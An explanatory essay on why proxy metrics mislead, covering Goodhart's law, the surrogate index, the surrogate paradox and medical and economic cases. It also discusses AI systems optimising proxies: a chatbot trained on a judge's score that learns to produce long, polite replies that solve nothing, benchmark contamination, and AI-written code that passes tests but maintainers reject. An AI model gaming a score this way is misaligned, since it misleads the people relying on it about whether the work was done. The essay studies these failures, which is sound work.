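# Why proxy metrics mislead: the wrong outcome, the wrong population, or a relationship that changed

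## What a proxy metric is and three reasons it can mislead

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of the outcome they care about. Schools exist so that children learn, but governments often judge them on test scores. People who want to be healthy count their steps. Gross domestic product stands in for a country's welfare, and citation counts for good research. Neth opens *Against Proxy Optimization* with these four cases. In each, the metric is related to the outcome but doesn't fully capture it. Economists, biologists and education researchers have studied how such metrics go wrong. The problem is especially pressing in machine learning, where most claims about a system's quality rest on a proxy.

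Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot and wants it to solve customers' problems. For 500 conversations in the spring, the company phones the customers two weeks later to ask whether their problems stayed solved. Otherwise, it relies on a score from one to ten that a second program assigns to each transcript. The *outcome*, Y, is whether the problem stayed solved. The *proxy*, S, is the score. The 500 conversations are the *source population*, meaning the people, cases or systems on which somebody measured the proxy or checked it against the outcome. Next year's conversations are the *target population*, meaning the cases that the company's decisions will affect.

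The relationship between proxy and outcome is the average outcome at each value of the proxy, written E[Y | S = s]. If 70 percent of the customers whose chats scored 8 had their problem solved, then E[Y | S = 8] = 0.7. That number describes a particular population at a particular time, which are easy to forget because the notation omits them. A manager who takes a score of 8 next year to mean a 70 percent chance that the problem was solved is assuming that the relationship in the spring sample still holds.

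Some proxies leave out part of what matters, as step counts leave out nearly everything about health except walking. Neth also describes proxies that include the right factors but weight them wrongly, and proxies that share no factors with the outcome and are useful only because they correlate with it.

### Why people use proxies

Usually the outcome arrives late, costs too much to observe, or is hard to define. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that click rates and quarterly earnings are available at once, whereas long-term trends have many causes and are harder to quantify. Cost was the obstacle in Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials wanted fewer rats but had no practical way to keep counting the living ones, so they paid for dead ones, and later just for tails. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), who tell this story in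 *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, add that even a perfect census would not have shown which resident to reward.

John and colleagues argue that proxies are close to unavoidable in any complex system that pursues a goal. Such a system can observe only some things and cannot foresee every consequence of what it rewards. It also has to choose between options, and ranking them consistently takes something like a single number, even when the goal has many aspects.

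Thomas and Uminsky go further and say that any metric is "just a proxy for what you really care about", which is a little too strong. If a health agency wants to eliminate smallpox, the number of smallpox infections measures its goal directly, though the number of *reported* infections is still a proxy. Most of the goals people set for AI systems are harder to measure directly.

### Terms from machine learning

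A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. In *training*, a computer adjusts the parameters to reduce a cost function, a formula that scores the model's errors on example data. Developers hold back some examples, the *test set*, and use them to score the finished model. A *benchmark* is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different developers compare their models. Benchmarks with automatic scoring are popular because they are cheap. The US standards agency NIST describes them as particularly useful to organisations that are short of time or expertise.

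Many tasks, such as summarizing a report, have no single correct answer. For these tasks, developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A *language model used as a judge* grades answers in an evaluation in place of people. The reward model and the judge are both proxies for human judgement, and human judgement is often a proxy too, since an answer can please a reader and still be wrong.

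Automatic marking also influences what people decide to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating steers evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score and away from the ability they set out to study.

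### Reading a proxy and steering by it

People use a proxy in two ways. *Reading* it means using it to learn about the outcome it stands in for. *Steering* by it means choosing, rewarding or training whatever raises it. The chatbot company reads its score when it checks the monthly average to see whether service has got worse. It steers by the score when it builds twenty versions of the chatbot and keeps the one that scores highest, or trains the chatbot directly on the score.

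Reading a proxy only requires that high scores and good outcomes occur together in the cases as they come, but steering by it requires that whatever raises the score also improves the outcome. Suppose the scoring program slightly prefers long, polite replies. This may do little harm while the company only reads the score, because replies vary in length about as much as they did in the spring, and the estimate from the 500 phone calls already reflects the preference. But if the company trains the chatbot to raise the score, the chatbot may come to write long, polite replies that solve nothing, because length and politeness are easier to produce than solutions. A score of 8 would then no longer go with a 70 percent chance of a solved problem.

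Training a model is steering by definition, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, because the process consists of improving a number.

Someone who only reads a metric can easily be misled when other people are trying to raise it. For example, a hospital may compare two models on a public benchmark after their developers have spent months raising their scores on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways developers can do this: training on public data that includes the benchmark's questions, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. The hospital can't tell from the score alone whether the developers used any of these methods.

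### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

The best-known statement about failing proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, after central banks had seen the money-supply figures they targeted stop tracking inflation, Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation.

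Most people know a later version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers on machine learning often quote this sentence and credit it to Goodhart. Goodhart himself has kept to the original, which he repeated in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023).

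The two sentences have different subjects. A statistical regularity is a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and inflation, or a test score and what the pupil knows. A measure is a single quantity. A target does not always spoil its own measure, though wording that leaves out the second quantity can suggest that it does. Davies's essay *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the example of a thermostat, which both measures the temperature and aims at one, without its readings becoming less accurate. The thermostat's target is the outcome itself, so there is no relationship that could break. Goodhart's wording correctly places the problem in the relationship, E[Y | S = s].

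Strathern was originally making a narrower point about examinations. In the passage that *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes, she goes on to say that the more people expect good exam results, the worse exams become at telling candidates apart. That can happen even if every candidate has honestly learned the material, because marks that bunch at the top can't be used to rank them. AI evaluators describe the same condition in benchmarks, which they call *saturated* when scores no longer separate the best models. A high score on a saturated benchmark may still accurately indicate ability, but it is of little use for choosing between two models that both score highly.

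Goodhart's own wording also fails as a universal law. The same essay reports a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Governments pressed food workers and schoolchildren to wash their hands, and clean hands are still associated with less disease. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, offers a reading that survives this objection. On this reading, the law is about regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Hand-washing is not a counterexample to that version of the law, because soap kills germs under any institutions.

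Both wordings require someone to apply pressure. Here, "Goodhart-style failure" more broadly means any case in which a proxy leads people to a wrong belief or decision about the outcome, whether or not anyone was trying to raise the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" more narrowly, only for cases where optimisation causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. A buyer who picks the wrong model because of a misleading number is no better off if nobody tampered with the number, so the broader sense suits a study of causes better.

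### Three questions to ask of a proxy

Before relying on a proxy, one can check whether anyone has measured the outcome itself, whether they measured it on the cases that matter, and whether the relationship they found still holds. A "no" to any of these is enough to make the proxy fail, even if no one is optimizing for the metric, and each problem needs a different fix.

*Did anyone measure the outcome?* Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), whose study Thomas and Uminsky retell, looked for the factors in medical records that best predict a stroke. The top predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, because the stroke label in the records was a billing code, not a direct measurement of who had had a stroke. To get the code, a patient had to reach a doctor, undergo the right tests and receive the right diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to identify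 people who use a lot of health care. It could still score well on a test set drawn from the same records, since the test set contained the same codes. More records would not have helped either. The remedy is to measure the outcome itself, even if only in a small sample, or to find a measure closer to it. The chatbot company is in a better position because it phoned 500 customers.

A proxy can mislead when it was checked on a different population from the one it is used on. Automatic essay-grading software gave students from mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did. The software rewarded length and sophisticated vocabulary, and those students did well on both, possibly, as Thomas and Uminsky report, because they were using memorised passages. Even a careful comparison with experts' marks on other students' essays could easily have missed this error, and adding more of those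 essays would only have made the estimate for that original group more precise. The proxy needs to be checked on a sample from the target population. The guide from the International Network recommends validating automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which here has to mean representative of the cases the decision will affect. If the chatbot company's spring calls were all about billing, it knows very little about how the score behaves on calls about technical faults.

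A proxy metric can mislead when its relationship to the outcome has changed, even if the original check was sound. For example, a benchmark that used to separate strong models from weak ones can stop doing so once its questions leak into the data on which developers train new models, a problem evaluators call *contamination*. Evaluators can slow this by keeping the questions private. Hennessy and Goodhart study a similar problem, in which a statistician fits a prediction model to clean data and publishes it, and people then alter their own data to get a better prediction. If the statistician doesn't allow for this, the predictions come out too high. Relationships can also change without anyone manipulating the metric, for instance when customers begin to ask about a new product. In either case, someone has to repeat the check on new cases. When people are trying to raise the metric, repeating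 the check will reveal the damage, but stopping it also requires changing what they gain from a higher number.

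## When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

Suppose the chatbot company has built a new version and wants to know whether it solves more problems. It can score the new transcripts tonight, but another round of phone calls would take weeks, so it wants to estimate the improvement by applying the relationship from the spring calls to the new scores. Medical researchers have long done something similar when they judge a cancer drug by tumour size before they can count deaths, and they call a short-term measure used this way a *surrogate*. Statisticians and economists have worked out fairly exactly what has to be true for a surrogate to give the right answer.

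### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that combines two sets of data. In the *experimental sample*, which represents the target population, researchers know who received a treatment, such as a drug, a smaller school class or a new version of a chatbot. They also have proxies measured soon afterwards, but not the outcome. In the *observational sample*, which represents the source population, they know the proxies and the outcome, but not who received the treatment. Both samples can also include background facts that the treatment can't have affected, such as age or earlier earnings.

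Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the procedure with an experiment that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds and asks whether it affects if the children finish high school ten years later. Researchers start with a separate group of young people who are already 18, and fit a formula that predicts graduation from school enrolment, test scores and height at age ten. Once the children in the experiment are ten, the researchers use the formula to predict each child's chance of graduating. Then they compare the average prediction for children whose parents got the money with the average for the rest.

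The prediction is called the *surrogate index*. It is still E[Y | S = s], but S now stands for several proxies, and the formula may also include background facts. If the formula is linear, the predicted effect on the outcome is the sum of the treatment's effects on the proxies, each multiplied by that proxy's weight in the formula.

The answer is right under three assumptions.

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
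- *Surrogacy*: once the proxies and background are known, the treatment says nothing more about the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition for clinical trials in 1989. In the example, two children with the same enrolment, scores and height must have the same chance of graduating, whether or not their parents got money. If the money also improves children's social skills, and those skills help them graduate, surrogacy fails.
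- *Comparability*: the relationship between proxies and outcome is the same in both samples. Athey and colleagues remark that researchers rarely state this assumption, although anyone who uses a surrogate relies on it.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats surrogacy and comparability as two versions of one requirement, that the relationship between short-term and long-term results stays the same. Surrogacy requires it to be the same with and without the treatment, and comparability requires it to be the same in past experiments and the current one.

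The samples also have to overlap. Any combination of proxies and background that occurs in the experiment must also be possible in the observational sample. If none of the chatbot company's spring conversations scored a ten, the company can't use the spring calls to learn what a ten means.

### Clicks, purchases and clickbait

Athey and colleagues use an online advertisement to show how a single proxy can go wrong. A shop wants to know whether a new ad will sell more of an item, but it looks only at clicks. An informative ad makes people interested in the item, which leads them both to click and to buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait ad gets people to click without making them any more interested in the item.

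Suppose 1,000 people see the old, informative ad. Of these, 100 click, 20 of the clickers buy, and nobody buys without clicking. The shop then shows a clickbait ad to another 1,000 similar people and gets 300 clicks. At the old rate of one purchase for every five clicks, it expects 60 purchases. If the new ad interests no more people than the old one did, the shop gets only 20, so the gain of 40 it predicted doesn't occur. Surrogacy has failed because a clicker's chance of buying still depends heavily on which ad they saw, at 20 percent for the old ad and about 7 percent for the new one.

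Athey and colleagues recommend using more proxies. If the shop also records how long visitors stay on its website, it will probably notice that people who came for the clickbait leave quickly. They also argue for judging schools on several tests, which reduces the damage from teaching to any one of them. An additional proxy helps when it captures an effect that the others miss, and it can also help as a second imperfect measure of the same thing, as when an oral exam supplements a written one. Neither kind of proxy guarantees surrogacy, since some visitors who stay for ten minutes are only curious.

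### Splitting the error into time, population and outcome

The error in such a prediction can be split by cause. The following split is original arithmetic, not a published result.

Let D[f] be the average of f under the new system minus its average under the old one, in the target population now. Let m(s) be the average outcome at proxy value s among cases that the old system handled. Since m can differ between populations and between dates, it needs two labels. For the chatbot company, "m source, then" is the relationship from the spring phone calls. The company looks up the score of every current transcript in that relationship, for both versions of the chatbot, and subtracts one average from the other. Its predicted gain is therefore D[m source, then], while the true gain is D[Y]. The predicted gain minus the true gain is the sum of three terms:

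| Cause | Term |
|---|---|
| Time | D[m source, then] − D[m source, now] |
| Population | D[m source, now] − D[m target, now] |
| Outcome | D[m target, now] − D[Y] |

The sum is always correct, because each quantity in the middle is added once and subtracted once. The time term is zero if the relationship has not changed since the company measured it, and the population term is zero if the relationship is the same in the source and target populations. The outcome term is zero under surrogacy. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the new system's cases look better on the proxy than they turn out to be. The old system drops out of this term because m target, now is by definition right about the old system on average. In the clickbait example, the shop's whole error of 40 purchases is in the outcome term, since the date and the kind of viewer stayed the same.

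Athey and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the total bias is the sum of a surrogacy part and a comparability part. Their comparability part doesn't distinguish a different population from a different date. They also define comparability over everyone in the experiment, including people who got the new treatment, so clickbait also violates comparability. If the shop pools both groups of viewers, only 10 percent of clickers buy, compared with 20 percent in its old records. Defining m on the old system alone keeps the new system's effects out of the time and population terms.

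A proxy can mispredict the level of an outcome and still correctly predict the difference between two versions. If problems at every score are now ten percentage points less likely to be solved than in the spring, the company overestimates both versions by ten points, and the predicted gain is unaffected. If the new version doesn't change the distribution of scores, D[m] is zero for every m, so the time and population terms are zero too. But the company would then predict no gain and miss any real one. Athey and colleagues similarly say of their own formula that failures of comparability do little harm when the treatment barely moves the proxies.

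The three terms can have opposite signs and cancel. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that all the assumptions hold, and fixing just one problem can make the prediction worse.

The split between time and population also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the relationship has changed in the source population but never in the target population. In the order above, the time term is not zero. If we instead move from source to target first, using the spring relationships, and then from spring to now, the time term is zero and the population term changes to make up for it. The total is the same, so a claim that drift caused half of an error means little unless the order is given.

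If the company tries the new version only on the source population, say billing customers, there is an additional population term, because the new version may raise scores more for them than for everyone else. This term is D-source[m source, then] − D[m source, then], where D-source is the same difference as D but taken only among those customers.

If nobody has recorded the outcome, we have no m for any population or date, so we can't estimate the terms. The stroke researchers described earlier had records of billing codes in place of strokes, so even an excellent index built from them would have predicted future billing codes rather than strokes. They would first have had to find out who really had a stroke. The chatbot company has outcomes for the old version, and could get them for the new one by calling a few of its customers.

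### Why more proxy data cannot reveal the failure

Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions, apart from the overlap conditions, jointly have no testable implications in the two-sample data. A violation of surrogacy therefore can't be detected from the two samples.

Suppose we fill in each missing outcome in the experiment by copying the outcome of somebody in the observational sample with the same proxies and background. The completed data satisfy surrogacy because the copying ignored who got the treatment, and comparability because every outcome came from the observational sample. They are also consistent with all the observed data. Since this works for any pair of samples, the samples alone can't be used to show that the assumptions are false.

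The shop has 300 clicks on the new ad and an old rate of one purchase per five clicks. It would have the same records whether the new ad was excellent or poor at producing purchases. Showing the ad to a million more people would give a more precise click rate, but the shop still couldn't tell which was true.

Researchers can test surrogacy only if they observe the treatment and the outcome for the same people. They can compare treated and untreated people who have the same proxy values, and any remaining difference in outcomes is evidence against surrogacy. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, concludes that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running at least some experiments long enough to observe the outcome. A single long experiment is enough to check how well an existing index forecasts the outcome. Building an index from experiments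 alone takes many more, at least one for each proxy.

The check is worth doing because surrogacy often fails. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes it as common in practice for treatments to affect the outcome through channels outside the proxy.

### The surrogate paradox

In the clickbait example, the new ad did nothing for sales. A treatment can also do harm, even though it raises the proxy and a higher proxy is associated with better outcomes. This is the *surrogate paradox*, and VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, showed that it can arise in only three ways.

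A treatment may improve the proxy but harm people through a path that bypasses it. People with lower LDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, yet some hormone replacement therapies lowered LDL and increased heart disease through other pathways, according to a review cited in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026). In the best-known case, a trial found that heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

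The proxy and the outcome may be correlated only because something else affects both. Suppose customers with simple problems are in a good mood, so their transcripts are friendly and score highly, and their problems also get solved. Friendly padding might then be correlated with solved problems even if it makes instructions slightly harder to follow. A new version that adds padding to every reply would raise the scores but solve fewer problems. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) starts from this difficulty, since the standard index can give the wrong effect when a hidden factor influences both the proxies and the outcome.

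The least obvious way a proxy can mislead is when the treatment raises it in one group of people but a higher proxy benefits a different group. Suppose a school counts hours of homework. For 40 of its 100 pupils, an additional hour a week raises the exam mark by five points. The other 60 are already overworked, and an additional hour lowers their mark by one point. If homework hours vary at random, each additional hour is associated with an average gain of 1.4 points (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1). The school then introduces a scheme that adds an hour only for the 60 overworked pupils. Average homework rises by 0.6 hours, and the average mark falls by 0.6 points. This happens even though the scheme affects marks only through homework and no hidden factor distorts the averages. The 1.4-point gain was a correct average across all pupils, but the scheme added homework only for those whose marks it lowers.

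A strong correlation between proxy and outcome doesn't prevent any of these problems, because it comes from cases without the new treatment. Surrogacy is a much stronger condition. If an index satisfies it and the other assumptions hold, the index gives the correct direction and size of the effect.

### Tests against long experiments

Researchers can test the method on a finished experiment by hiding the long-term results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, evaluators randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. The programme there raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

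Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results for Riverside to imitate an analyst who could not wait for them. They built the index on data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
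|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

*Estimated effect on employment over nine years, in percentage points. The true estimate from the experiment is 6.4.*

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. The index had a standard error of 0.6 points, against 1.2 for the full experiment. It can be more precise because it leaves out outcome variation that the proxies don't predict.

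This result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy in one way, because part of the outcome was already known. The outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, and the proxies included employment in the first six. With only three quarters of data, an analyst's estimate would have been a third too low, and the analyst could not have known it. Using the full data, Athey and colleagues found clear violations of surrogacy with one to three quarters of proxies, but no sign of a violation with six. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) estimated how the same programme's effect varied between people, and found that errors similarly fell as the number of quarters rose from two to twelve.

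Comparability failed even at six quarters. People in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same proxies and background, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The prediction may still have held because the test measures a uniform shift between places, which cancels when one subtracts the control group from the treated group. Dropping either assumption leaves a wide range of possible effects. With six quarters of data, the range is −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy but with comparability, and −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability but with surrogacy.

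A result from one programme in one state could be luck. Bernard and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in development economics, which ran for 5 to 20 years and covered cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, among other programmes. They used each trial's own control group as the observational sample, so the comparability assumption nearly holds by design and their results mainly test surrogacy.

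The index underestimated the effects by roughly half on average. Across five ways of building it, the average error was about −0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with an average true effect of 0.105, though for some of the methods the average error was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Standard errors were again smaller, at 52 percent of those from the full trials, so an analyst would have reported the low figure with more confidence than the correct one.

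Bernard and colleagues give two explanations. The proxies probably missed some of the ways the programmes helped people, such as better social skills after deworming. They also suggest that the prediction formulas pull everyone's predicted outcome towards the average. This second explanation is less convincing, so missing proxies seem to be the main problem. A perfectly correct E[Y | S = s] also varies less than the outcome, yet the treatment effect on it is still right if surrogacy holds. Moreover, ordinary linear regression, which does no deliberate shrinking, had about the same error as the methods that shrink deliberately.

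Bernard and colleagues also found that the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which ranged from almost zero to 0.92, had no detectable relationship with the error in the estimated effect. A formula can predict outcomes very well from things that the treatment never changes. Adding background facts to the formula should have reduced the average error, but it made it slightly larger. They think that leaving these facts out created an upward error that happened to offset part of the downward one. They advise against relying on this, since there's no reason to expect the two errors to offset each other in the same way elsewhere.

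Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several experiments. This would help if each entry covered many trials. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index with no error in one study may still fail in others, and proposes estimating how the error varies across a population of trials.

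When no such record exists, an analyst can at least check how much the answer depends on surrogacy. Fan and colleagues vary the strength of the association between treatment and outcome that remains once the proxies are known, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero corresponds to surrogacy, and recompute the effect for each value. They assume comparability throughout.

They tried this on a trial in Pakistan that gave productive assets to poor households, with 446 treated and 408 untreated. The proxies were five measures of welfare after two years, and the outcome was the value of the household's assets after three. They split the households at random into two samples and hid the outcomes in one and the treatment in the other. Assuming surrogacy, the estimated effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It became significantly positive once the remaining association passed about 0.032,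 a tiny departure from surrogacy on this scale. Across the whole scale, the effect could be anything from a loss of $132 to a gain of $149. Most real uses of an index will be harder, because here the proxies were measured only a year before the outcome and the random split made the samples comparable.

Fan and colleagues also correct a claim in Athey and colleagues' paper that, without surrogacy, the data can't rule out an effect of any size when the outcome has no upper or lower limit. The data can rule out some effects because comparability fixes how widely outcomes vary at each proxy value, which limits how much outcomes can differ between treated and untreated people.

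Their most useful result for practice is that the surrogate index is too low if treated people do better than untreated people with the same proxies, and too high if they do worse. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a positive effect, which works in the first case. That case is plausible for smaller school classes, which may improve skills that tests don't capture and that later raise earnings. It's a bad assumption for a website that shows more advertisements, where revenue rises at once but annoyed customers buy less later.

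## First cause: the right outcome was never measured

A surrogate index needs at least one dataset that records the outcome. Many proxies have no such dataset. Someone needed a number and used one that was already in a database, and people eventually stopped noticing that it didn't measure what they had wanted to know.

The right outcome can go unmeasured because an analyst chose a convenient *label*, the quantity a machine-learning model learns to predict, as when billing codes stood in for strokes. It can also go unmeasured because a proxy records only part of what matters, as a step count does for health. The two problems overlap, since a medical bill also leaves out most of what makes a person ill, but their fixes differ. An analyst can sometimes replace a bad label with a better one from the same records, while adding what a partial proxy leaves out usually means collecting new data.

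### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and easier appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital's programme was for the patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted what each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost is a tempting proxy for need because insurers record it and sick people cost more on average.

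The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The software predicted cost well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients above the 97th percentile, whom the hospital automatically considered for the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. At the same level of illness, the health system spent roughly $1,800 less a year on a Black patient, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that difference. As with the stroke codes, a test on held-back records would not have exposed the problem.

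Obermeyer and colleagues also had diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could train new models on the same patients with other labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group was Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7 percent. The manufacturer then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined cost with health, and this cut the bias by 84 percent. (At equal scores, Black patients had originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With the new label they had 7,758 more.)

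Changing only the label produced a large improvement, but the count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It misses undiagnosed illnesses, so the remaining bias may have been larger than the study could show.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors often gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs did.

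The researchers first gave each patient a drug and monitored the heart. They then randomised only patients in whom a drug had worked. For extra beats, that meant a reduction of at least 80 percent. So the drug was already known to improve the proxy in everyone who then took it. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

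Most of the excess came from rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. These disturbances caused 43 deaths and cardiac arrests among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on the placebo. The drugs removed extra beats that were mostly harmless in themselves, but they apparently also made lethal rhythms more likely, which a count of extra beats doesn't measure.

Doctors had seen patients on these drugs die. But 3.5 percent of the placebo group died too, and a doctor treating a few dozen such patients could not have noticed that the rate had more than doubled. More heart monitoring would not have helped, because the recordings looked excellent. The researchers had to count deaths in two comparable groups. Doing so with about 1,500 patients overturned a common treatment in less than a year.

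### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

The doctors were optimising a proxy, but not very hard. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete proxy without limit.

In the model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

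One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

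Neth gives a smaller example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Total value is x + y. Resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. The best affordable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, and that the world starts with 3 of each. One path to the proxy's maximum looks like this:

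| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first there are unused resources, so happiness can rise without lowering beauty. After that, every gain in happiness lowers beauty, and by more per point as happiness rises. The last quarter-point of happiness lowers beauty by two points.

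Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

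The proof applies only if the omitted attribute uses resources that could raise the proxy instead. This is often realistic when the resource is money or a teacher's time. It's less realistic when the proxy can't rise without the omitted attribute. If pupils must be healthy to do well in tests, a school that cares only about test scores still has a reason to look after their health, but only as far as that raises scores.

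An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition under which it is. For any level of value u, consider the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u. If this set is *compact* (closed, and bounded in every direction) for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, compactness means that a big enough change in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world bad.

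Neth's first objection is that the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough to make things worse overall. If the world in the example starts with 2 of each feature, total value starts at 4, and maximising happiness alone raises it to 4.25, even though beauty is gone. The second objection is that compactness rules out any value function with a limit to how bad things can get. Proxies can clearly fail in a world with such a limit, so the condition excludes cases it should cover.

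Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest total value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

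A start with 3 of each feature satisfies both conditions. A start with 2 of each satisfies only Minimal Balance.

To assume Actual Balance is almost to assume the conclusion. The theorem already shows that the omitted features end at their minimum, and the condition adds only that such a state is worse than the present one. But this also makes the condition useful in practice, because few people can say whether their values satisfy a compactness condition, whereas most software companies can say whether they would be worse off than now if their code became impossible to maintain.

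These results describe only the end point of optimisation. They don't show how soon the damage starts, and in the table the first step was an improvement.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Developers of AI systems optimise heavily for scores that a computer can calculate, so what those scores omit deserves particular attention. Programming is a good place to look for such omissions, because a computer can easily test whether code works but can't so easily assess its quality.

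SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to a project's code, and the change counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer, who is responsible for the code, also has to read the change and agree to merge it. (OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, but mainly for a different reason, that models had seen some of the problems in training.)

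In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

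The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so their decisions are noisy. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, which gives a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted an adjusted score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

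A baseline from 47 changes is rough, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. By a simple calculation, the true acceptance rate for human-written changes could plausibly be between 55 and 81 percent. Even at 55 percent, the gap would be about 16 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

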